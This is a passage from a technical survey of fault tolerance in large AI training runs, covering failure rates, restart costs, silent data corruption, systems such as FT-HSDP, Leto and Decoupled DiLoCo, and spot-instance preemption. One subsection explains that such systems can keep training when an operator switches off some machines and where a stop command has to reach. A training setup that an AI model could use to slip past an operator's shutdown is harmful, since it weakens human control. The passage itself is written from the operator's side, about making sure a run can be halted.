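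Some of the findings should apply to larger runs. Six of the eight configurations (seven arrangements, one of which had two versions) stopped completely after losing one process. Even with a surviving copy, a job couldn't recover if the software couldn't reconnect the remaining chips. Keeping copies on two partners should protect the state when two machines fail, but the job still halted.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. The V100 dates from 2017, the test programs were simpler than full language models, and eight GPUs put almost no load on shared storage. With 1,024 machines at Livermore, saving to memory was 234 times as fast as saving to shared storage, so disk's advantage in FailBench could easily reverse in a large run.

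## How often large training runs fail and what a restart costs

Large training runs usually stop every few hours, and restarting one can take from a minute to several hours. Loading the checkpoint is often a small part of that time, because finding the fault and rebuilding the job take longer.

### The record up to 2025

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions in the 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned, for maintenance or for changes to the settings or data. Meta attributed about 78% of the other 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The most common causes of the unplanned interruptions were faulty GPUs (148), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54), and network switches and cables (35). The paper gives the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.

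Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. It therefore lost less than 130 hours, including time spent redoing work, or under 17 minutes per interruption.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has published figures for a whole platform. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, list about 55,000 incidents in three months, from 778,135 training jobs of all sizes:

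| Kind of incident | Share | Most common example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with a clear error | 71.7% | Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs |
| Failure without a clear error | 11.0% | A job that hangs |
| Deliberate restart | 17.3% | A change to the code or data |

When there was a clear error, ByteDance usually noticed the failure within about a minute and found the faulty machine in 2 to 15 minutes. A hang is much harder to diagnose because the job prints nothing and all the machines are waiting for each other. One hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose.

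Even a clear error may not reveal the cause. In one month, jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs had 62 failures in which a program tried to access memory it wasn't allowed to use. Infrastructure faults caused 21 of these, and the engineers' own code caused the other 41.

ByteDance tries to get the job running again before it knows exactly what went wrong. Its system removes any machine that live checks have flagged. If further tests find nothing, it restarts the job on the same machines in case the fault was temporary. If that fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the code. In 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a flagged machine resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, and reverting the code 9%.

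When a job hangs, the system records which function each process is running. Most healthy processes are stuck at the same point, so the system looks for the exceptions and removes the whole group of machines they belong to. In one case it removed six machines and restarted the job. Engineers then spent several days testing the six and found defects in two. The method removes some good machines, but training can resume on thousands of others before the fault is diagnosed. A three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training.

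### Meta's larger runs

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, as in the Llama 3 cluster, that is about nine a day, or one every 2.6 hours. Hardware again caused 78% of them, but the mix had changed:

| Cause | Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | Later job, about 32,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
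| Devices on PCIe, the connection inside a server | not listed | 18.0% |
| Communication timeouts | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPUs, apart from memory | 35% | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |

Meta credits the drop in faulty GPUs to work on particular defects and to removing malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. The job still spent 95–97% of its time on useful training.

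For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give one failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 minutes of training out of every 18, or 44%.

That figure depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that a failure occurs every 18 minutes, which Salpekar and colleagues call an estimate in one place and production data in another. At the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would fail only once every 50 minutes, and a ten-minute restart would leave 80% of the time for training. The second assumption is that failures are evenly spaced. If they arrive at random, some will hit a job that is already restarting and add less than ten minutes of lost time. Daly's formula then gives a useful share of e^(−*R*/*M*), or 57%, where *R* is the ten-minute restart and *M* is the 18-minute mean time between failures.

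However, neither the 44% nor the 57% figure accounts for redone work. Meta's new system for this scale saves to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes on average, a conventional job would complete only about one in six of those intervals without a failure, so it would have to save far more often.

### What happens during a restart

Salpekar and colleagues divide the restart into four parts:

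| Part | Time | Effect of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Getting machines | Up to 5 minutes if the job gives back all its machines, much less with spares ready | Depends on the method |
| Connecting the GPUs | About 200 seconds on 98,000 GPUs | 17 seconds on 16,000 |
| Starting the software, checking the machines and loading the checkpoint | Not given separately | Grows little |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step | Varies widely between tests |

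The first step is slow because the program has to prepare its data loader and compile code for the GPUs. Connecting the GPUs is the main problem at larger scales, because the time this takes grew about twelvefold when the number of GPUs grew sixfold. Meta could run only one test at each size, so the individual timings are rough. The list leaves out the time needed to detect the failure.

Loading the checkpoint is only one item in the third row, so faster loading can't shorten a restart much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a similar result for one restart during reinforcement learning, where restoring the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the first completed step.

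Keeping a job's machines during a restart saves more time. When engineers changed a job's code on 16,384 GPUs, Wan and colleagues measured a delay of 768 seconds if the job gave up its machines and queued again, and 65 seconds if it kept the machines and their software in place. ByteDance also avoids some restarts by holding changes that aren't urgent until the next failure, or for 24 hours if the job keeps running.

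A restart may also fail. Lablup recorded 12 series of automatic retries on its 504-GPU cluster, with 73 attempts in total, and only four series ended with a running job. The median gap between attempts was 11 minutes. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when operators restarted the job by hand, though the operators may have had the harder cases. Three of the cluster's 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job.

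### Where Beam's lost time went

The Beam pretraining run took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. Its goodput was 77.0%, so it lost about five days. The job recovered from 103 interruptions, and the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting down and rescheduling took 5.5 minutes of that, and starting the training program took 4.2. If the average was also 9.7 minutes, the 103 restarts took only 0.69 days in total.

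The report's figures imply about 473,000 training steps of about 3.1 seconds each. Beam saved every 250 steps, or about every 13 minutes, so an average failure meant redoing about 6.4 minutes of work.

| Where the time went | Days | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Other uses of the cluster | 1.70 | 34% |
| Restarts | 0.69 | 14% |
| Redone work | 0.46 | 9% |
| Remainder | 2.19 | 43% |
| Total | 5.04 | 100% |

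The remainder probably comes from a few long outages, which would raise the average recovery time without changing the median much. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions several power failures that disabled every machine, problems with shared storage, and broken network cards that left the job hanging until a timer killed it. If recoveries account for the whole remainder, they averaged about 40 minutes, four times the median.

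Redone work may also explain some of the remainder, because the company changed how often it saved checkpoints during the run. But to explain all of it, the interval between checkpoints would have had to average about 1,450 steps, nearly six times the reported 250.

Reflection relaunched the job for the last 20% of the steps with a set of fixes, and goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The fixes may not explain the whole increase. If the 1.7 days of other use came before the relaunch, goodput up to that point was already about 81% with those days excluded.

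The job also lost a lot of time to slow steps after each restart, which count toward goodput. It took a median of 34 minutes to regain 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to regain 95%. In 19 cases it crashed again before it got there. Over the whole run, the GPUs averaged 18% of their theoretical maximum speed, compared with 21% in steady running. This loss of about one seventh was equivalent to 2.4 days of training at full speed, more than three times as long as the restarts themselves took.

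### Silent data corruption

Faulty hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. GPU memory has error-correcting codes to guard against this, but according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two language models, the arithmetic circuits have no such protection. In synchronous training the damage spreads quickly, because one chip's wrong gradient is combined with the others and every replica applies the same wrong update.

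The latest checkpoint is normally sound after an ordinary crash, but silent corruption may have damaged it, because the job keeps saving after the errors begin. Suppose a run saves every half hour, a chip starts making harmful errors just after 9:00, and engineers notice at 21:00. The last 24 checkpoints may all contain the damage, so the safe choice is to return to the one from 9:00 and lose 12 hours of work. A crash would have lost about 15 minutes of work on average. Engineers can return to the 9:00 checkpoint only if they kept it and know when the errors began.

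That time can be hard to establish. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption with a healthy machine, and ran identical training on both. During pretraining, the two models in each pair had almost the same error even as their weights drifted apart. One faulty machine matched its partner for 450 steps before the drift began.

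Despite this drift, most models fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the data differently. But on one machine, the error jumped near the end of fine-tuning for one task, and the finished model scored zero on that task. In three other cases, the error jumped earlier and training recovered. The researchers ran each of these models entirely on one faulty machine, so the effects should be weaker in a large run where nearly all the machines are healthy.

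A run therefore needs to return to an old checkpoint only when the damage is serious and someone notices it late. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that the size of an error doesn't reliably predict its harm, because some large errors fade while others affect later updates. When an error is detected early, much less work has to be repeated. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that recomputing the latest step was enough to limit the damage if the system caught a harmful update immediately, though their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

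The Laguna team regularly checks that all replicas have identical weights. This can reveal a chip that applies an update wrongly, but not an error that entered a gradient before the exchange, because the replicas would still match. During one run, the team found a machine whose faulty arithmetic had pushed the overall size of the gradients to about a million. They removed it, and training continued after a short period of correction. The machine had also been used in earlier runs, where it caused only subtle symptoms.

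Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare replica that repeats another replica's work at each step and compares the gradients. In a run with 128 replicas, like Llama 3's, this would need less than 1% more chips. But it would check each replica only once every 128 steps, so it could easily miss a machine that rarely makes mistakes.

Finding the faulty machine can take longer than the restart. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to values above 10 million. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines behind one fault, and the Nvidia diagnostic tool it uses catches only 70% of such machines.

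When other tests don't find the faulty machine, ByteDance repeats part of the training on small groups of machines. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, it first makes six groups of four in numerical order. If the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result, one of those four is faulty. ByteDance then regroups the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both failing groups. This works if there is one faulty machine and the fault appears in both tests.

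### Will failures limit the size of training runs?

Epoch AI concludes that failures won't limit the size of training runs, at least in the near or medium term. It estimates that with Meta's storage and a model the size of Llama 3, a cluster could grow to about 70 million chips before a save took as long as the average time between failures. If each chip instead copied its 4 gigabytes of state to four others at 50 gigabytes a second, a save would take 0.32 seconds and the limit would rise to about 560 million chips. For the larger models that such clusters would train, the limit is in the billions or beyond.

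Meta ran into serious trouble at 100,000. Part of the difference is the failure rate. Epoch AI assumes one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, but the rate varies a lot between runs:

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 50,000 |
| ByteDance, three-month run (2025) | 9,600 | 14 hours | 134,000 |
| ByteDance, one-month run (2025) | 9,600 | 7.7 hours | 74,000 |
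| Meta (2026) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |

The ByteDance rows count only failures that its system resolved, so they may be too favorable.

But the failure rate isn't the main reason for the disagreement. At 100,000 GPUs, Epoch AI assumes a failure every 30 minutes, while Meta's figure is one every 18 minutes. With Epoch AI's figure of 2.43 seconds per save, saving and redoing work would take 5.2% of the time at Epoch AI's failure rate and 6.7% at Meta's, both of which would be tolerable.

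What separates them is restart time, which Epoch AI's calculation of the limit leaves out. Epoch AI expects spare machines and copies in memory to make recovery faster, but its separate five-minute estimate covers only reading the checkpoint. Reconnecting the GPUs and the slow first step together took over six minutes in Meta's tests. The table uses Epoch AI's own failure rate and shows the share of time left for training, before any loss from saving and redone work:

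| GPUs | Time between failures | 10-minute restart | 5-minute restart | 30-second restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 72% | 85% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 4% | 19% | 85% |

If a restart took ten minutes, a million GPUs would do far less useful work than 100,000. The larger job would have to restart in 30 seconds to spend 85% of its time training, but Meta took more than three minutes to connect 98,000 GPUs.

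Epoch AI's argument therefore shows that saving checkpoints won't limit scale. Its broader claim about failures holds only if restarts become much faster as clusters grow, or if a failure no longer stops every chip. Meta's solution is to let the healthy replicas continue training while the broken one recovers.

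## Keeping a training run going while part of it recovers

Meta's system, FT-HSDP (Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism), removes only the replica that contains the broken chip. The other replicas keep training, and the repaired one rejoins later.

### How Meta's system loses and regains a replica

When one replica disappears, the others still have all the weights and the optimizer state. Replicas communicate with each other only during the gradient exchange, so only that step has to handle replicas leaving and joining. Salpekar and colleagues therefore wrote a new gradient exchange and kept the NCCL library for communication inside each replica.

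A step works like this:

1. Each replica reports the number of its next step to a shared service. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy and train that step.
2. The chips that hold the same slice of the model exchange gradients in a ring, each sending to one neighbor and receiving from the other. The CPU manages the connections, so it can drop a dead neighbor and connect to the next one. NCCL leaves this job to the GPU, which handles such decisions badly. An earlier Meta prototype had to restart every machine to rebuild the connections.
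3. If a replica fails, the exchange stalls. After 60 seconds the other replicas treat it as dead.
4. Each surviving replica checks whether all its own chips finished the exchange. If they did, it updates its weights and moves on. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.

A failure can happen when some replicas have finished the exchange and others haven't. One replica may then be ready for step 100 while the rest still have to repeat step 99. The replicas that are behind catch up the same way a repaired replica does.

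Suppose a repaired replica stopped at step 96 and the others are about to train step 100. While they compute their gradients, it copies their state from the end of step 99. As with a background save, the copy is consistent if it finishes before the update. The repaired replica then contributes a gradient of zero to the gradient exchange, receives the total, and applies the same update as the others. It starts step 101 with the same weights as the others, although it processed no data for step 100.

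The copy has to finish within one step, or about 20 seconds, to avoid delaying the other replicas. Each GPU fetches only its own slice, and the healthy replicas share the job of supplying the data. A small file, updated at every step, records how far each replica has read through its training data, so the repaired replica neither skips nor repeats any.

Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the computing power lost in a failure. But each replica must hold the whole model, so each GPU would have to hold a larger part of it. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

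### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues ran 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings, and killed one replica. All training stopped for about three minutes. The 60-second wait and the repeated step account for less than half of that. A system that prevents sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. Meta later worked out solutions to both and expected a stall of about 90 seconds, but had not repeated the test. After the stall, the other 11 replicas trained at their normal speed. When the twelfth returned, it delayed them by another 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow.

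Meta's headline figure of a three-minute stall, down from ten minutes, adds the expected 90 seconds to the measured 100 seconds. The stall in the test lasted about 4.7 minutes.

The increase in useful time from 44% to 80% is also a calculation. It assumes a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute repair. In each 18 minutes, the run then has all its replicas for 8 minutes, 11 of the 12 for 7 minutes, and none for 3:

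(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%.) With the stall from the actual test, the same formula gives 72%. If failures came every 50 minutes, as the record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job would suggest, useful time would rise from 80% to 93%.

The comparison is unfair to FT-HSDP in that it ignores redone work, which FT-HSDP limits to a single step. The system still needs ordinary checkpoints in case something like a power cut stops every replica.

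At Epoch AI's failure rate, a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, so a three-minute stall would be far too long. Faster detection would help. Meta has a tool that looks for the GPU the others are waiting for, and it found the right machine in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberate failures. FT-HSDP doesn't use it yet.

### Does a changing number of replicas harm the model?

When a replica is missing, each step uses less data, so the combined gradient is noisier. Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect on 256 GPUs by training models with 3 billion active weights on 500 billion tokens of text. In the harshest tests, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps.

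The error fluctuated more while replicas were missing, but the final models were about as good as those from undisturbed runs, both on the training data and on separate tests of coding, reasoning, math and general text. Lowering the learning rate during a failure reduced the fluctuations. The best method multiplied the rate by the square root of the share of replicas still working. With 9 of 12 replicas, the rate would fall to 87% of its usual value.

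These results are encouraging, but the models were much smaller than the one in the 98,000-GPU test, which was too short to measure quality. The models were also compared after training on the same amount of text, and a run with failures takes longer to get through that text.

### Gemini 2.5 and its spare parts

Google has used a similar method for a complete training run. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company trained the model on several groups of 8,960 TPUs (Google's own AI chips) in more than one data center, and hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After a failure, the system dropped the affected "slice" of chips and continued with the rest at about 97% of normal throughput. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken ten minutes or more.

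The chips were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time, or two minutes an hour, went to changing the number of slices. That is equivalent to four 30-second interruptions an hour, whereas four ten-minute waits would have taken 40 minutes. The other half of the lost time went to rare cases in which the method failed. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging the model. Excluding those steps, goodput was about 89%.

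Google also reduced the damage from silent data corruption. When a step produced suspicious numbers, the system immediately repeated it and compared results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed a hardware fault. Finding the faulty chip took a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier runs.

Google's hardware makes it easier to replace a broken part. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes blocks of 64 chips connected by optical switches, which use tiny mirrors to redirect light. A job can use working blocks from anywhere in the machine, so a spare doesn't have to be next to the block it replaces. The Ironwood supercomputer has 144 blocks. Four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of them and leave 16 spare.

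### Training without waiting for the others

FT-HSDP and the Gemini 2.5 system both stop all the chips briefly after a failure. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a way to avoid this pause. It divides the chips into "learners", each of which trains its own copy of the model on its own data. A central synchronizer collects one part of the weights at a time in the background, rather than having the learners exchange gradients at every step.

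For each part, the synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners. It calculates how each learner's weights have changed since the last exchange, combines these changes into one update, and sends out the result. A broken or slow learner misses that round, and the others continue.

The Google team simulated large clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average, nearly six times the rate in the Llama 3 run. The table shows goodput for a conventional run, for one that can drop slices as Gemini 2.5 did, and for eight learners:

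| Chips | Time between failures | Conventional | Dropping slices | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The learners' weights drift apart between exchanges, so the computation differs from synchronous training. The team reports that the finished models performed comparably on text and image tasks. But its real training runs used only thousands of chips, with batch sizes adjusted to imitate failures in a much larger cluster.

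### Leto: restarting from memory that survived

Some failures, such as a brief network outage or an error in a small part of the memory, end the training program on a machine but leave the machine usable. A program's memory is normally lost when the program ends, so *Leto* keeps the weights and optimizer state in a separate process, the state manager. Another process, the shadow trainer, waits on the same GPUs with its software loaded and its connections to the other machines open. After a crash, the shadow trainers on all the machines take over together, using the preserved state. The whole job pauses, but it loads no checkpoint and repeats at most one step.

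A crash in the middle of an update is harder to repair, because some weights have already changed and others haven't. Restarting the update would change the first group twice. Leto avoids this by updating the state in small chunks. For each chunk, it saves the old values, applies the update, and then records that the chunk is finished. If the program dies during the third of four chunks, the shadow trainer keeps the first two, restores the third to its old values, and updates the third and fourth using the gradients still in memory.

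This adds 0.6% to the time each step takes, while copying the entire state before each update adds 7.1%. Leto also keeps parity data in the computer's ordinary memory and can use it to rebuild up to 16 damaged pages in every group of 1,024.

Every ten steps, the researchers killed a process during an update and removed as many pages as Leto can rebuild. The training error still matched that of an undisturbed run. In speed tests on clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds. For a model with 49 billion weights, it took 19 seconds, compared with 88 for a version of GEMINI that kept copies in memory and had a spare machine ready.

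In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every ten minutes, Leto spends 95–96% of the time on useful training, but only if every failure leaves the hardware usable. If half of the failures do, Leto gains 3.5 to 4.3 percentage points over the GEMINI version, and if none do, it is slightly worse. ByteDance resolved 23% of failures with a plain restart, and at that share the gain would be roughly 1.5 points. One study of a 256-GPU system found a share of 73%, so the benefit could vary a lot between clusters.

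The simulation also seems to underestimate how long conventional restarts take. Its figures imply that the GEMINI version recovers in less than two minutes at this scale, while Meta needed more than three minutes just to connect 98,000 GPUs. Correcting this might favor Leto, which opens its connections in advance.

### A network that avoids broken links

A broken cable or switch can end a run by cutting off a chip, even though it doesn't damage the model's state. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains how the company and its partners dealt with this. In their earlier networks, one failure often crashed the job or stalled it for many seconds while the switches computed new routes.

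The new protocol, MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection), divides each transfer into packets and sends them over hundreds of routes at once. Each packet carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the packets can arrive in any order. If a packet goes missing, the sender stops using that route, resends the packet on another, and later tests whether the first one works again. An overloaded switch can also lose packets. The switch therefore forwards only the packet's header, and the receiver requests the data again, which keeps the sender from treating the route as broken.

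MRC can avoid a broken route within tens of microseconds. It also splits each network card's connection among four or eight separate networks, so a chip can lose one link and still communicate.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, by Araujo, Chow and colleagues, describes a training job on 50,000 GPUs in which a faulty optical component repeatedly cut one link on each of three machines. Throughput fell by about 25% for a minute and then recovered without a restart. During another job, on 75,000 GPUs, operators rebooted four switches. In the case the paper describes in detail, training slowed briefly when the switch first failed, and the reboot had no effect on training.

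MRC can't keep a job running if the optical component on a network card fails, because the card then loses all its links. It also doesn't help when a GPU breaks. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a perfect network would have prevented at most about one interruption in seven, even if it had eliminated every communication timeout.

### SPARe: extra work to cover for missing replicas

*SPARe* keeps each step's data complete even when replicas are missing. It assigns every share of the data to several replicas, but each replica normally processes only one. After a failure, the survivors rearrange the work to cover the missing share. Since they work in lockstep, even one missing share usually requires a second round of computation from all of them.

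In simulations of 600,000 GPUs, with a failure every five minutes and an hour for each restart, SPARe finished 40–50% sooner than a method that always processes every share several times. It still took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as a run without failures. FT-HSDP avoids this extra work by training on less data while a replica is missing, and Meta's small-scale tests suggest that this does little harm. The simulations didn't compare SPARe with FT-HSDP.

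### Why switching off some machines may not stop the run

Switching off one machine halts a conventional run within seconds, at least until the job restarts. The systems in this section recover from this as they would from a failure. Meta tested its system by killing a replica, and Leto's developers tested theirs by killing training processes. If an operator did the same to stop a run, it would probably be training again within seconds or minutes. Cutting off one of Meta's four buildings would remove about three of the 12 replicas, and the other nine could in principle continue at three quarters of the usual speed.

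Such tools are also available outside the largest companies. PyTorch's *torchft* is open-source software for continuing a run through errors. According to PyTorch, Monarch recovers from the loss of machines without stopping the whole job.

Unless the operator can shut down every machine, a command to stop has to reach whatever controls the whole job. For Gemini 2.5, this was a single program that coordinated all the chips. In FT-HSDP, the replicas check in with a shared service before every step. That service would be a natural place to tell them all to finish the same step, save and exit.

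Decoupled DiLoCo could be harder to stop because its learners don't wait for the synchronizer, but they use its step count to determine when training is over. Under the published algorithm, if someone switched off only the synchronizer, the count would stop rising and each learner would keep training its own copy of the model. The operator would have to send a stop signal through the synchronizer while it was still running, or halt every learner separately.

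## Computing on machines that can be taken back at short notice

Cloud companies rent out idle machines, called spot or preemptible instances, at a discount on the condition that they can take the machines back at any time. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises savings of up to 90% on the ordinary "on-demand" price, and Google Cloud offers up to 91% off its Spot VMs.

A spot instance at a third of the on-demand price is cheaper if it spends more than a third of its time on useful work. A job with checkpoints can usually do this easily. *SkyNomad* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that starting to fine-tune a model with 14 billion weights on eight GPUs takes 5 to 10 minutes. A machine that lasts only an hour can therefore train for more than 80% of that time, although some of that training repeats lost work.

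### Why the owner takes a machine back

According to its *Spot Instance interruptions*, AWS reclaims machines mainly to use the capacity elsewhere, and sometimes for maintenance or to retire old hardware. A customer who sets a maximum price also loses the machine when the spot price rises above it. Microsoft's *Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines* gives similar reasons. Google doesn't tell customers why it preempted a particular machine.

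Companies use the same arrangement inside their own clusters. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a month of records from a 10,365-GPU cluster at Alibaba, where high-priority tasks can displace low-priority ones. The preemption rate for low-priority tasks averaged about 49.5%, but ranged from 2.31% at quiet times to 93.53% at the late-morning peak. The paper's new scheduler forecasts each department's demand, lends out fewer GPUs when it expects a surge, and preempts the tasks that are least disruptive to interrupt. It cut the preemption rate by 33%.

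### How much warning a program gets

In January 2015, AWS began giving two minutes' notice before taking back a Spot Instance (AWS, 2015). AWS's *Spot Instance interruption notices* still gives the same figure and recommends that programs check for a notice every five seconds. Customers can have AWS hibernate the machine, but hibernation then begins as soon as the notice appears.

By default, Google's cloud sends a shutdown signal without earlier warning, then cuts the power up to 30 seconds later. Customers can choose to get 120 seconds' warning before the signal, though Google still labels this option a preview. Microsoft warns only customers who ask for it. Its guides differ on whether 30 seconds is the maximum or the minimum warning, so it would be unwise to count on the full 30 seconds.

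None of the three companies guarantees the full warning. AWS's *Prepare for Spot Instance interruptions* says that a machine may be taken back before the notice arrives. AWS also sends an earlier signal when a machine is at elevated risk of preemption, but it doesn't specify a time.

Many supercomputing centers have similar queues for spare capacity, with very different rules:

- On Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, urgent jobs can displace others. ALCF's *On-Demand Queue Enabled on Polaris* warns that the displaced jobs may be "killed without any warning".
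- Pitt CRC's *Preemptible Partitions*, from the University of Pittsburgh, gives jobs 30 seconds between the stop signal and the kill.
- NERSC's *QOSes and Charges*, from a US Department of Energy computing center, protects jobs from preemption for their first two hours.
- NCAR, the US atmospheric research center, gives ten minutes' notice and charges a fifth of the normal rate.

The range from nothing to ten minutes suggests that the length of the notice period is largely a matter of policy.

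### What a notice period allows

A model with 13 billion weights has a checkpoint of about 180 gigabytes. The table shows how fast a job must write to save it within each notice period, and how much the job could save in that time at 1.2 gigabytes a second, the speed that Wang and colleagues assume for cloud storage.

| Notice period | Speed needed for 180 GB | Most a job can save at 1.2 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
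| 10 minutes | 0.3 GB/s | 720 GB |
| 2 minutes | 1.5 GB/s | 144 GB |
| 30 seconds | 6 GB/s | 36 GB |

At 1.2 gigabytes a second, the save takes 150 seconds, 30 seconds longer than the two-minute notice AWS gives. A job also can't spend the whole notice period saving. If it takes five seconds to detect the warning and 20 seconds to finish a training step, it has 95 seconds left to save with a two-minute notice, or five seconds with a 30-second notice. The required speeds rise to 1.9 and 36 gigabytes a second. The job can avoid waiting by saving the state from the end of the previous step, but then it has to repeat the unfinished step.

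If the owner takes back just one of the job's machines, only that machine's part of the state is at risk. With the checkpoint split evenly over four machines, each part is 45 gigabytes. Sending one part to cloud storage takes 38 seconds, but sending it to a neighboring machine takes about one second on a 400-gigabit network like the one Wang and colleagues used.

A copy on a neighboring machine is much less safe against these interruptions than against ordinary hardware faults, because the neighbor may be interrupted soon after. Kim, Song and colleagues recorded 2,635 interruptions of spot instances on AWS and Azure, Microsoft's cloud (*Ding-Dong Ditch*, 2026). When two machines of the same type in the same zone (one or more data centers within a region) were both interrupted, the second followed within a minute in over 85% of cases and within three minutes in 92.9%. Machines of one type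 in one zone come from the same pool of spare capacity, so a shortage affects them together.

A job can rely on the warning alone only if the save fits easily into the notice period and the job could afford to start again from the beginning after a crash or a late warning. Most long jobs need routine checkpoints as well, but good warnings let them save less often. If a job manages to save after a share *p* of its interruptions, only the others destroy work, and the average time between those is *M*/(1 − *p*). The best interval becomes

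*T* = √(2*cM*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a job is interrupted once an hour and each save takes 30 seconds. Without warnings, the job should save every 7.7 minutes and would lose 12.9% of its time to saving and redoing work. If it can save in time after nine warnings out of ten, it should make regular saves every 24 minutes and would lose 4.1% of its time, plus less than 1% for the saves made after warnings.

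Programs that only run a trained model have little progress to save, so an interruption loses time mainly to reloading the model. Phung and Thain (2026), in *StickyInvoc*, found that loading took 85–92% of the time needed to answer one query with five small language models on a desktop GPU. In their system, one task loads the model and leaves it in memory for many short tasks to use. A preemption then loses only the short task in progress, if another machine already has the model loaded. On 20 stable GPUs, sharing the loaded model cut the time for 150,000 queries from 10,400 seconds to 2,900.

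### Predicting a preemption

Predicting a preemption would give a job more time to save than the official notice allows. In *Argus*, Chakravertty and Ravvan (2026) built a system that collects spot prices every five minutes and uses them to estimate the risk of losing a machine. When the risk is high, the system triggers a save and moves the job to another machine. It also responds to AWS's two-minute warning.

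They tested the response to the warning on a real AWS cluster by sending themselves a realistic imitation of it. The job was training a small image classifier whose checkpoint was only 3.8 megabytes. It saved within about a second, and a replacement resumed it about 75 seconds later. Only the pass through the data that was in progress was lost.

The comparison between prediction and simpler methods used a different setup, a synthetic job on a local machine that a test program killed at random. The table shows the average results of five runs with a kill every two minutes on average:

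| Method | Runs completed | Work lost | Total time | Saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saves | 5 of 5 | 202 s | 362 s | 0 |
| Save after a two-minute warning | 5 of 5 | 169 s | 328 s | 4.8 |
| Save at fixed intervals | 5 of 5 | 4.3 s | 159 s | 24 |
| Save and move on a prediction | 1 of 5 | 0 s | 353 s | 222 |

Prediction did badly because the system acted ten minutes before each expected kill, and with kills two minutes apart it was nearly always saving and moving the job. In a further test with kills every 20 seconds, acting only two seconds ahead lost no work and finished the job slightly sooner than saving at fixed intervals. Acting 60 seconds ahead made the job take almost three times as long. Chakravertty and Ravvan conclude that a system should act just far enough ahead to complete a save.

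This is sensible advice, but the experiment doesn't show that Argus can predict preemptions. The lead time was a setting in the test, and the real risk model learned to predict price rises of more than 1% rather than preemptions. The poor result for warnings may not hold on real clouds. When kills arrive at random every two minutes on average, 63% of the gaps are shorter than the notice period, so many warnings would have to come before the job had restarted. A real job that moves to a new machine after a warning would usually have longer before the next kill.

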